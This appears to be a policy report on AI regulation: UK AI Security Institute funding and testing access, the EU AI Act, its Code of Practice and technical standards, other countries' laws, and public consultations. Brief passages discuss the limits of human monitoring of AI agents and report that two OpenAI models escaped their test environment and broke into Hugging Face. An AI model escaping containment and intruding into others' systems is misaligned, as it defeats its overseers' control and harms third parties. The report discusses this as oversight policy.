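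The team replied with a narrower version of the problem, which assumes that human judges are wrong on a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The debate should be designed to report uncertainty whenever that many mistakes could reverse the result. For example, if an answer depends on 1,000 human judgements and 1% of them may be wrong, the system should report uncertainty whenever changing the ten most important judgements would change the answer. This is a much better research problem, but somebody still has to find out how often human judges are wrong.

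The Institute hopes to draw in many more people this way. It thinks existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists, because many of the problems can be solved separately. But the same post says that no known technical method is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A government that funds this research may not get a solution in time, and it would be unwise to plan as if it will.

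### Who receives the grants

The Alignment Project, which the Institute leads, is the main British fund for this work. It started in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined its backers, it had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. If the whole sum goes to those projects, they will receive an average of £450,000 each.

The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes a separate Challenge Fund, which offers academics and non-profits up to £200,000. The maximum would pay one researcher for less than a year and a half at the Institute's top rate for most staff. It is enough for a university team to test an idea, but not for many experiments on the largest models.

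The fund covers misuse as well as loss of control. One of the hardest problems it describes is that safeguards on downloadable models can be removed. The Institute also says that human checks on an AI agent's suspicious actions won't be reliable beyond a certain level of capability. It cites these limits as a reason to pay for alignment research now, while the checks still help.

British ministers announced larger sums in October 2026. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the additional £120 million for the Institute will pay for testing, research and the development of technical standards. The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems, £60 million for cyber defence, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how Britain should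 prepare.

Job losses received less than this in the research agendas. Ministers say they want the work to help people get jobs, but the money is still spent on understanding the problem.

Companies also contribute to public research. The British government is investing £100 million in a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value, and scientists can do useful work with them. But the government is accepting large gifts from two companies whose products it tests, which makes the concern about impartiality in the first-wave study harder to dismiss. Ministers could reduce this conflict of interest by separating the people who negotiate the gifts from those who decide what to publish about the models.

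In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri warn the Institute against becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it could easily overstretch them. Reviewing proposals does take experts away from testing, but a hundred people can't solve alignment by themselves, and under the safety-case method, someone who understands the gaps has to judge which proposals would fill them. If another agency handled contracts and payments, the Institute's researchers could concentrate on judging proposals.

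### Access by permission

The British Institute can spend its money on any research it chooses, but it needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. Even so, DSIT reported that the Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. When Anthropic decided not to release Mythos publicly because of its hacking ability, the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The Institute published findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

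In September 2026 the arrangement broke down. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. Anthropic then launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, explaining that "they're American companies".

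Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The concern is reasonable for a model that can find software flaws, but it is odd to apply it to an ally's testers when the companies have already launched the models.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had changed its mind by 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Testing before release is valuable mainly because a developer can still fix a flaw before criminals find it, so even a one-day delay is too long if the model goes on sale in the meantime.

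Supporters of voluntary testing can reasonably argue that a company may be franker with scientists who can't fine it, and that a legal duty could lead its lawyers to decide what the testers see. Aviation offers some support for this, since American pilots report their own mistakes to a scheme that NASA runs, partly because they wouldn't trust the aviation regulator with the information. The legal advice that Casper and colleagues quote, about engineers' emails turning up in court, also suggests that companies are careful about what they tell anyone who could use it against them.

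The direct evidence from AI is weaker. CFG suggests that the European Union's AI Office may find it harder to win companies' trust because it both tests models and enforces the law. Some developers told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, but a regulator could also hire good scientists. Companies still don't tell the institute how they train their models, even though it has no power to punish them. A better test would compare what one company tells the institute and the AI Office about the same model.

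The pilots' scheme also works alongside a regulator that can ground an aircraft. For frontier models, Britain has confidential arrangements but no regulator with a comparable power. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, in a letter published on the UK Parliament website.

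A British law would have helped in September, but perhaps only a little. It would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a legal reason to refuse the White House's request. They might still have obeyed their own government and launched later in Britain, a much smaller market for them than the United States.

American testing is also formally voluntary, but the government can put pressure on companies in other ways. An executive order in June 2026 promised a voluntary process for sharing models 30 days before a wider release, and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to stagger a release later that month, before the process existed. Two weeks earlier, the White House had sent Anthropic an export control directive. American officials saw the September models first, although their testing centre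 has a fraction of the British budget, so a government's leverage over a company seems to matter more than its spending on testers.

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the planned American review will cover only closed models, which developers keep under their own control. Britain's AI Security Institute can test open models after release without asking permission. On its website, the Institute reports that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the Institute lost access to closed models again, it could still use open ones to study roughly what closed models could do several months before, but its warnings would come too late for the first people attacked.

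## What governments put into law and technical standards

Britain's AI Security Institute tests closed models with their developers' permission, while the European Union's AI Office can demand access. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has also been able to order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. But the legislators who gave it these powers wrote broad duties without defining a safe model. They left the details to others, some of whom work for companies that have to comply.

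### From a risk to a duty in the AI Act

The AI Act, which became EU law in 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mainly by how people use them. The European Commission's introduction to the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Companies may sell systems for these uses if the systems meet requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most chatbots, companies only have to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The Act sets no requirements for minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters.

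General-purpose models don't fit this scheme, because the same model can mark an essay, sort CVs and write a poem. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a legislative timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, the Parliament and the Council of national governments added a separate chapter on these models to the European Commission's proposal. Developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* states that developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents.

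The legal definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers large-scale harm from a model's most powerful capabilities, including harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The definition is broad enough to cover mass unemployment, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as examples, and doesn't mention jobs.

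The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, but doesn't specify how many tests to run or what result is good enough. It similarly requires hiring tools to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Different people fill these gaps for the models and for hiring tools.

| Decision | High-risk systems, such as hiring tools | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
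|---|---|---|
| Which products the duties cover | Parliament and Council | Parliament and Council, through a computing threshold; the Commission can add models |
| What the duties mean in practice | Experts in the European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Independent experts who drafted a Code of Practice |
| Whether that document fits the law | Commission | Commission and member states |
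| How to apply it to one product | The company | The company, through a safety framework that it writes itself |
| Whether the company has complied | Mostly national authorities | AI Office |

### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. One of the experts, Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the international AI safety report. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act.

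The Code turns "assess and reduce the risks" into procedures. A company writes a safety framework, identifies the risks of each model, tests for them, and reports the results to the AI Office. The company also decides, within broad limits, how much risk to accept.

Commitment 8 of the Code, on who manages risk inside a company, leaves much open. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must define and assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. If a model turns out to be good at hacking, for example, the owner of that risk might be the head of the product team, who decides whether to delay the launch. An internal auditor might provide assurance by checking that the team ran the tests it reported.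 A company could meet the commitment even if its auditor had little influence.

The Commission published that analysis fifteen months after the Code, because companies needed more clarity about what the commitment meant. The analysis applies the usual methods of legal interpretation, draws on practice in other dangerous industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist. A company's lawyer therefore has to read the law, the Code that explains it, and the analysis that explains the Code. This may be unavoidable when the technology changes faster than the law, but it gives unelected people a lot of influence.

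Letting companies design their own procedures has advantages, because their staff know the models best and a rule that named particular tests could be out of date within a year. But the AI Office then has to judge each company's framework, and needs to know whether the company's account of its tests is true.

### The AI Office as a regulator

In guidance on its new powers, the European Commission says its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. If these fail, the Commission's AI Office can demand information or access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

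The AI Office shares supervision of AI products with other authorities. If one company makes both a chatbot and the model behind it, the Office usually supervises both. If a German firm builds a recruitment tool on an American company's model, a German authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems that EU institutions use. Member states have been slow to put in place the national authorities this arrangement depends on. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, though the deadline had passed the previous August.

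In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI already had duties under the Act, but the AI Office could not fine it for another few weeks.

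The Office soon used its formal powers, sending its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests about a week later and says they went to more than 30 companies. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

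Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and how they had affected the EU. A few months of questions don't prove that the Office is weak, because a regulator should collect evidence before it orders a recall. But the Office depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In an open letter, three civil society groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the ability to check these declarations, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

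### Technical standards and the missed deadlines

High-risk systems depend on harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. According to its *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, includes experts from industry, academia and civil society, who join through national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't help draft the standards.

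Once the committee has finished the standard, the Commission checks whether it fits the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard a "presumption of conformity". Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it complies.

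The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a new one of August 2025. In 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reported that members had struggled to agree on what the new standards should cover, which had tested the committee's ability to make decisions. This is a predictable problem when decisions require consensus, because anyone who dislikes a requirement can prolong the discussion.

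The AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications", after consulting an advisory forum, if no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable time (artificialintelligenceact.eu). These specifications were also late, so legislators changed the timetable instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

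The regulation delays the AI Act's requirements for testing and human oversight by sixteen months. Its main reasons include late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The committee responsible for the standards had no power to change the law, but its lateness contributed to the delay. A woman unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool in 2027 can still use discrimination law, but she can't rely on the delayed requirements.

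Some products could remain exempt after the delay ends. If a company has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early. Most software changes often enough that the exemption should eventually lapse, although there will be arguments over which changes count as significant.

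Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the other direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the Omnibus's changes mostly cosmetic because they gave more time without fixing the underlying problem. People who want stricter rules can agree with part of this, since another sixteen months may not be enough if the standards committee can't agree on what accuracy requires.

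In October 2026 the European Commission published the reference to the first harmonised AI standard, EN 18286:2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). It covers quality management, a company's procedures for designing, checking and monitoring its systems. An international standard for managing AI already existed, but the Commission wanted a new one because the older standard's goals differed from those of the AI Act. Good procedures make a good product more likely, but they don't set a limit on how often exam-scoring software may give a pupil the wrong grade.

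The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. That presumption, the strongest legal protection, is therefore available only for products that are easier to test, which is probably sensible.

### A ban that didn't wait for a standard

The regulation that postponed the duties for hiring tools also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

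Legislators settled the questions of value themselves. They required consent to be explicit and specific, limited the ban on adult images to realistic depictions, and exempted some medical uses. A company breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its app and it hasn't taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them, even if the app was meant for something else.

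Lawmakers left the technical details to engineers. The regulation's introduction suggests filtering training data, teaching models to refuse, and detecting abuse. It treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the danger. The legal duty therefore becomes stricter as safeguards improve, without a new vote. But if the whole industry is slow to improve them, the standard courts apply may stay low.

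A company that runs an image generator on its own website can block users who repeatedly try to make fake nude images of their classmates, but a developer who has released a model for download can't. Legislators therefore required only corrective measures that are reasonable for the way a company distributes its system, including open-source release. As a result, the ban will probably work better against commercial "nudify" apps than against a boy with a downloaded model. The ban also covers some users, but the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use, so prosecutors would normally need a criminal law to charge him.

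The ban became law less than five months before it applied, with no harmonised standard. Legislators could act quickly because they broadly agreed that the practice was wrong, and because a court can recognise a fake nude without measuring anything. A ban on unfair hiring software would be much harder to write in the same way.

### Korea, China, Japan and two American states

Other governments divide the work differently, and they also differ in how much a company stands to lose by ignoring them.

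| Law | Main duties | Who supplies the detail | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Code of Practice, then the company | Generally 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Manage risk in high-impact uses and the largest models; label generated content | Science ministry, through decrees and guidelines | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
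| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | The company | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | The company, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's measures on generative services | Pass a security assessment; control content | TC260 and other standards bodies | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
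| Japan's AI promotion law | Cooperate with government policy | Government guidelines | None |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. The Californian maximum is about $1 million for one violation, and the Korean maximum is about $20,000. The Californian and Korean fines alone wouldn't persuade a large company to obey the law, but it might obey to avoid a public dispute with a government.

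Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the European Act, it sets special rules for uses such as health care, hiring and loans, and for models that require very large amounts of computing power. A minister can change much of the detail by decree, so Korea doesn't have to wait for a standards committee. The duties are binding, but the science ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so 2026 is in practice a year of guidance.

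China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion. In a 2024 technical document, TC260, the standards committee behind China's AI Safety Governance Framework, set numerical criteria for this assessment. It told companies to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and to reject the data if more than 4% failed. The committee chose the 4% threshold, but its list of content to avoid begins with violations of "core socialist values", which were chosen by the state.

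China prepared its rule requiring companies to label AI-generated content together with a mandatory national standard on how to do it, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. This avoided Europe's problem of a legal duty with no technical detail. Chinese officials could coordinate the two more easily because they control both processes and don't need consensus among independent experts.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like chatbots. Companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. A reminder might have done little for Eugene Torres, the accountant whose chatbot fed his delusions, but the draft at least covers adults like him.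 It would also set, by administrative order, when a company may alert someone else about a private conversation.

Japan's 2025 law is mainly a plan for promoting AI. Companies have a duty to try to cooperate with government policy, and ministers can investigate harmful cases and offer guidance, but the law contains no fines. This approach is reasonable if companies care about their standing with the government, but it offers little protection against a foreign app whose owner doesn't.

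California and New York concentrate on catastrophic risks from the largest developers. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Developers covered by SB 53's main duties must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and follow what they publish, but they choose the tests and limits themselves.

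California and New York both considered limiting the release of AI models but enacted disclosure and reporting requirements instead. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law closer to the one California enacted. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

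### The American federal position

President Donald Trump's administration opposes robust regulation of AI, and much of the debate in Washington has been about whether states may regulate it instead. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) count one AI-related state law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024 in *Regulating AI*. The administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with a threat to withhold federal money from states that ignored it, but Congress rejected the proposal in 2025.

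In December 2025 Trump tried another method, signing an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make one expensive to defend, and a small state may decide that its AI bill isn't worth a lawsuit.

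The argument for a single federal law is good in principle. A company that sells the same model everywhere would rather follow one rule than fifty, and a national agency could have more expertise than a state legislature. But overriding state laws without putting federal ones in their place would leave chatbot users with fewer protections.

On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reported. Penalties for a violation that lasted a year could reach about $91 million. The department already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the regulator would be in the same department as people who know how to test models.

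According to the Financial Times article that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. This makes Congress less likely to simply override state law, but it doesn't make a strict federal law likely, since Trump could veto one and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to overrule him.

State officials may also be less eager to regulate than the fight with Washington suggests. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. The reports consistently emphasised benefits over risks, and their discussion of risks was often brief and vague. These committees help decide which problems become bills, so risks that the reports barely discuss are unlikely to lead to legal duties.

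### Which problems get binding duties

The firmest limits in these laws cover harms that legislators already agree are wrong and that a court can recognise. Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example. California's protections for children who use companion chatbots also fit this pattern, and so do China's content rules, if agreement among officials counts, rather than agreement among the public.

Laws on catastrophic risks mostly impose duties of process and disclosure. Developers must run tests, record the results and report incidents, but they largely decide for themselves what level of danger should stop a release. Europe goes further than the American states because it also requires developers to reduce the risk, and the AI Office can order them to do more. Much of this pattern matches the advice of Casper and colleagues, who recommended process rules when evidence is weak.

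These laws contain almost no binding rules on job losses. A developer in California has to report a dangerous incident, but it doesn't have to tell anyone that its new agent can replace a call centre.

Hiring tools are a partial exception, because the European Union made the duties binding even though people disagree sharply about fairness. It then postponed those duties, while the ban on sexual deepfakes went ahead. Korea also has binding duties for hiring systems, with small fines and a grace period. These two cases suggest that legislators can agree fairly easily to regulate a contested subject, but that the disagreement returns when somebody has to write the details.

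How strict a law is seems to depend less on the severity of the harm than on whether the government knows what compliance looks like. China has exact rules for labelling AI-generated pictures, whereas California lets a company describe its own approach to catastrophic risks such as loss of control.

Even a binding duty is hard to enforce if the government doesn't hear about failures. Fewer than 30% of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

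### Who should settle questions of value

Critics of Europe's approach object that it treats questions of rights and values as technical and lets standards bodies decide them. If exam-scoring software marks 100,000 pupils and gives 1% of them the wrong grade, a standard on accuracy could accept those 1,000 mistakes, reject them, or require a teacher to check every failing grade. If the mistakes fall mostly on pupils who speak another language at home, the standards body also has to decide whether an acceptable average error rate is enough. Engineers can calculate these figures, but they have no special authority to decide which pupils should bear the errors.

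The committees' membership makes this worse. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Companies can pay someone to attend meetings for years, whereas a disability charity may have one person for all of its technology policy. The AI Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40* reproduces, states that a balanced representation of interests "should therefore be encouraged". This does not require balance or fund charities to attend, though the Commission does give the standards bodies some money to make the process more inclusive.

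The committees' work is also hard for outsiders to see. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked for more openness about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November). The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but access to a finished standard doesn't show who argued for a weaker version.

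Foreign governments also take an interest in standards. In November China's National Data Administration announced that European bodies had adopted a Chinese-led international standard on the quality of AI training data, according to 第一财经's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026). Adoption alone doesn't give the standard a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Governments wouldn't celebrate such an adoption if they thought standards were only about engineering, though there is nothing sinister about a good standard written by Chinese experts.

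Defenders reply that legislators lack the knowledge and speed to do this work themselves. They are right about knowledge, since few members of parliament could specify how to test whether an AI system resists manipulated inputs, and legislators shouldn't try. Migineishvili and colleagues note that American state policymakers also often have limited technical expertise and institutional resources.

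Speed is a much weaker argument for standards over legislation in this case. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the Parliament and Council completed it in less than eight months. The standards bodies took more than three years to produce one of the standards they had been asked for. Legislators had an easier task, since they were mostly changing dates and adding a ban, but they can clearly move quickly when they want to.

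The Commission reviews every harmonised standard before giving it legal effect, which protects against standards that contradict the Act. The review helps less where the Act is vague, because officials can't check a 1% error rate against a law that requires "appropriate" accuracy.

A committee can avoid deciding how much harm is acceptable by telling each company to choose and document its own limit, but companies have even less claim to make that decision. Europe's planned assessment of effects on fundamental rights has a similar weakness. From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to complete one before they start using them, on a template that the AI Office is drafting. Filling in the form may lead a bank to consider whom its credit software might harm, but the bank, which has an interest in the answer, will still have to decide how much harm is too much.

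A better division is for elected or publicly accountable officials to set the limit and for technical experts to decide how to measure it. American agencies did something like this for hiring in 1978, when they adopted the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, officials generally treat the difference as evidence of discrimination. A tool that shortlists 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women selects women at half the rate of men, so an employer using it would have to justify the difference.

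The rule is crude because, if only five women apply, selecting one more or one fewer changes their selection rate by 20 percentage points, so chance could determine whether the employer meets the threshold. Statisticians know how to deal with small samples, and a standards committee is a good place for them to do it. But the 80% threshold was a judgement about how much inequality to tolerate, made by public officials whom voters could at least complain about.

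## What governments ask the public, and what becomes of the answers

Governments sometimes ask people what they want before officials set a threshold. They use written consultations, surveys, citizens' panels and, occasionally, a vote.

| Form | Typical question | Who answers | What comes out | What binds the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | What do you think of this proposal? | Anyone who hears about it and has time to write | Comments, often from people with a stake | Usually nothing, beyond a duty to ask |
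| Survey | Which of these do you prefer? | A sample that resembles the population | Percentages | Nothing |
| Citizens' panel | What should happen, now that you have heard from experts? | Dozens or hundreds of people, usually drawn by lot | Recommendations, sometimes with before-and-after opinions | Usually a promise to listen |
| Local vote | Yes or no? | Voters in one place | A decision | The result, if the measure changes local law |

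### Written consultations

In 2023 President Joe Biden told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology, to consult the public about open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The agency asked 52 questions and gave people five weeks to answer.

In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) found that 241 of the 326 replies came from individuals, including 81 sent anonymously, and 30 came from companies. Most people answered only one or two of the questions, some seemed confused by them, and a few sent tweets or artwork. Alan Davidson, the agency's head, had publicised the consultation mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks. Most people who gave their names had a direct stake in the subject.

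Most of the consultation replies supported open models. But Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 47% opposed it. The poll is probably a better guide to public opinion than the replies, even though the group that published it favours stricter rules and 30% of respondents didn't know.

The agency's final report advised against restricting open models for the time being, as most respondents wanted. But it gave no details of their comments, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether the comments made any difference. Aaronson tried to ask the staff, who agreed to a discussion and then cancelled it.

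Under American law, an agency writing a binding rule must invite public comments before the rule takes effect, and a court can strike the rule down if officials ignored important ones. The NTIA had no such duty because it was writing advice for the White House.

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared this consultation with one in Australia and one in Colombia. The Australian percentages below cover the 447 submissions that the government published.

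| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Open models | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Time allowed | Two months in 2023 | Five weeks in 2024 | Just over a week in 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Approximate population per response | 50,000 | 1 million | 700,000 |
| Largest groups | Individuals 36%, companies 24% | Individuals 74%, companies 9% | Academics 58%, private sector 25% |
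| What followed | A published response after five months | A report with no details of the comments | A final roadmap after six days |

Aaronson and Moreno rated the three governments on a scale that runs from informing the public to handing it the decision. They concluded that all three had informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but none had really changed its policy in response.

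That verdict fits Colombia best. The science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The final version kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones. That is possible in six days with 73 responses, but readers can't check it.

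The verdict is a little harsh on Australia, where officials also held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Their published response cited particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual, and linked the public's concerns to commitments. For example, several people had asked for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails. The concession was small, especially as the government later abandoned its plan for mandatory guardrails, but respondents could see what officials had done with their suggestions.

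A change of policy is also an imperfect test of whether a government listened, because if most respondents support a proposal, the minister should probably keep it unchanged. A record of which suggestions officials rejected, and why, would be more useful.

Even a government that replies in detail can take a long time to do so. An Australian Senate committee on the adoption of AI invited written submissions from the public and finished its report in November 2024. The Australian Government (2026) published its response sixteen months later, in March 2026, and organised its overview around capturing the opportunity, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. Such a response answers the committee's recommendations, so people who wrote to the committee have to work out for themselves what happened to their suggestions.

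### Surveys

Surveys reduce the problem of hearing mostly from people with a stake, because researchers choose whom to ask, but the results depend more on the wording of the questions. If 70% of people tell a pollster that they support "government safety rules for AI", that figure may combine people who care about safety, people who distrust technology companies and people who want rules of any kind.

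A conjoint experiment separates them by asking people to choose between packages whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw two invented proposals for regulating AI side by side and picked one. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

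- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation.
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Each person made nine of these choices, three each about AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks.

The method works because the features of each proposal vary at random. Across thousands of choices, safety and innovation proposals were about equally likely to come from governments and about equally likely to be international. If people still chose the safety proposals more often, the proposals' purpose must have been the reason.

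They did choose them more often, about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for the innovation proposals. This gap of 12 percentage points was much larger than the preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules, which were about 3 points each.

Lundgren and Tallberg found little sign that the features influenced one another, so their effects can be added up. A proposal with average appeal wins 50% of the time, and each feature raises or lowers that by half its gap. An international safety proposal from governments would win about 59% of the time (50 + 6 + 1.5 + 1.5), and a national innovation proposal from firms about 41%. Averaged across national and international proposals, a safety proposal from firms would win about 54.5% of the time and an innovation proposal from governments about 45.5%. People cared more about what a rule was for than about who wrote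 it. The poll on "government safety rules" couldn't have shown this.

Preferences differed somewhat between countries. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, while in China it was too small to be statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

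Many of these opinions may not be very firm. People picked the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered almost as much as whether it was about safety. This doesn't bias the results, because safety proposals were equally likely to appear in either position. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, but the results were much the same without them.

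Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American government's emphasis on innovation is out of step with its citizens. That is a fair reading, but their question did not require respondents to accept anything in exchange for safety, such as a later medicine or a lost job. The British government tests new rules by whether they would unduly dampen innovation, and a minister can't judge that from a survey without such trade-offs. Researchers could add a trade-off as a fourth feature, such as a one-year delay to new products, and see how much of the 12-point gap remained.

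### Taiwan's assembly and the anti-fraud law

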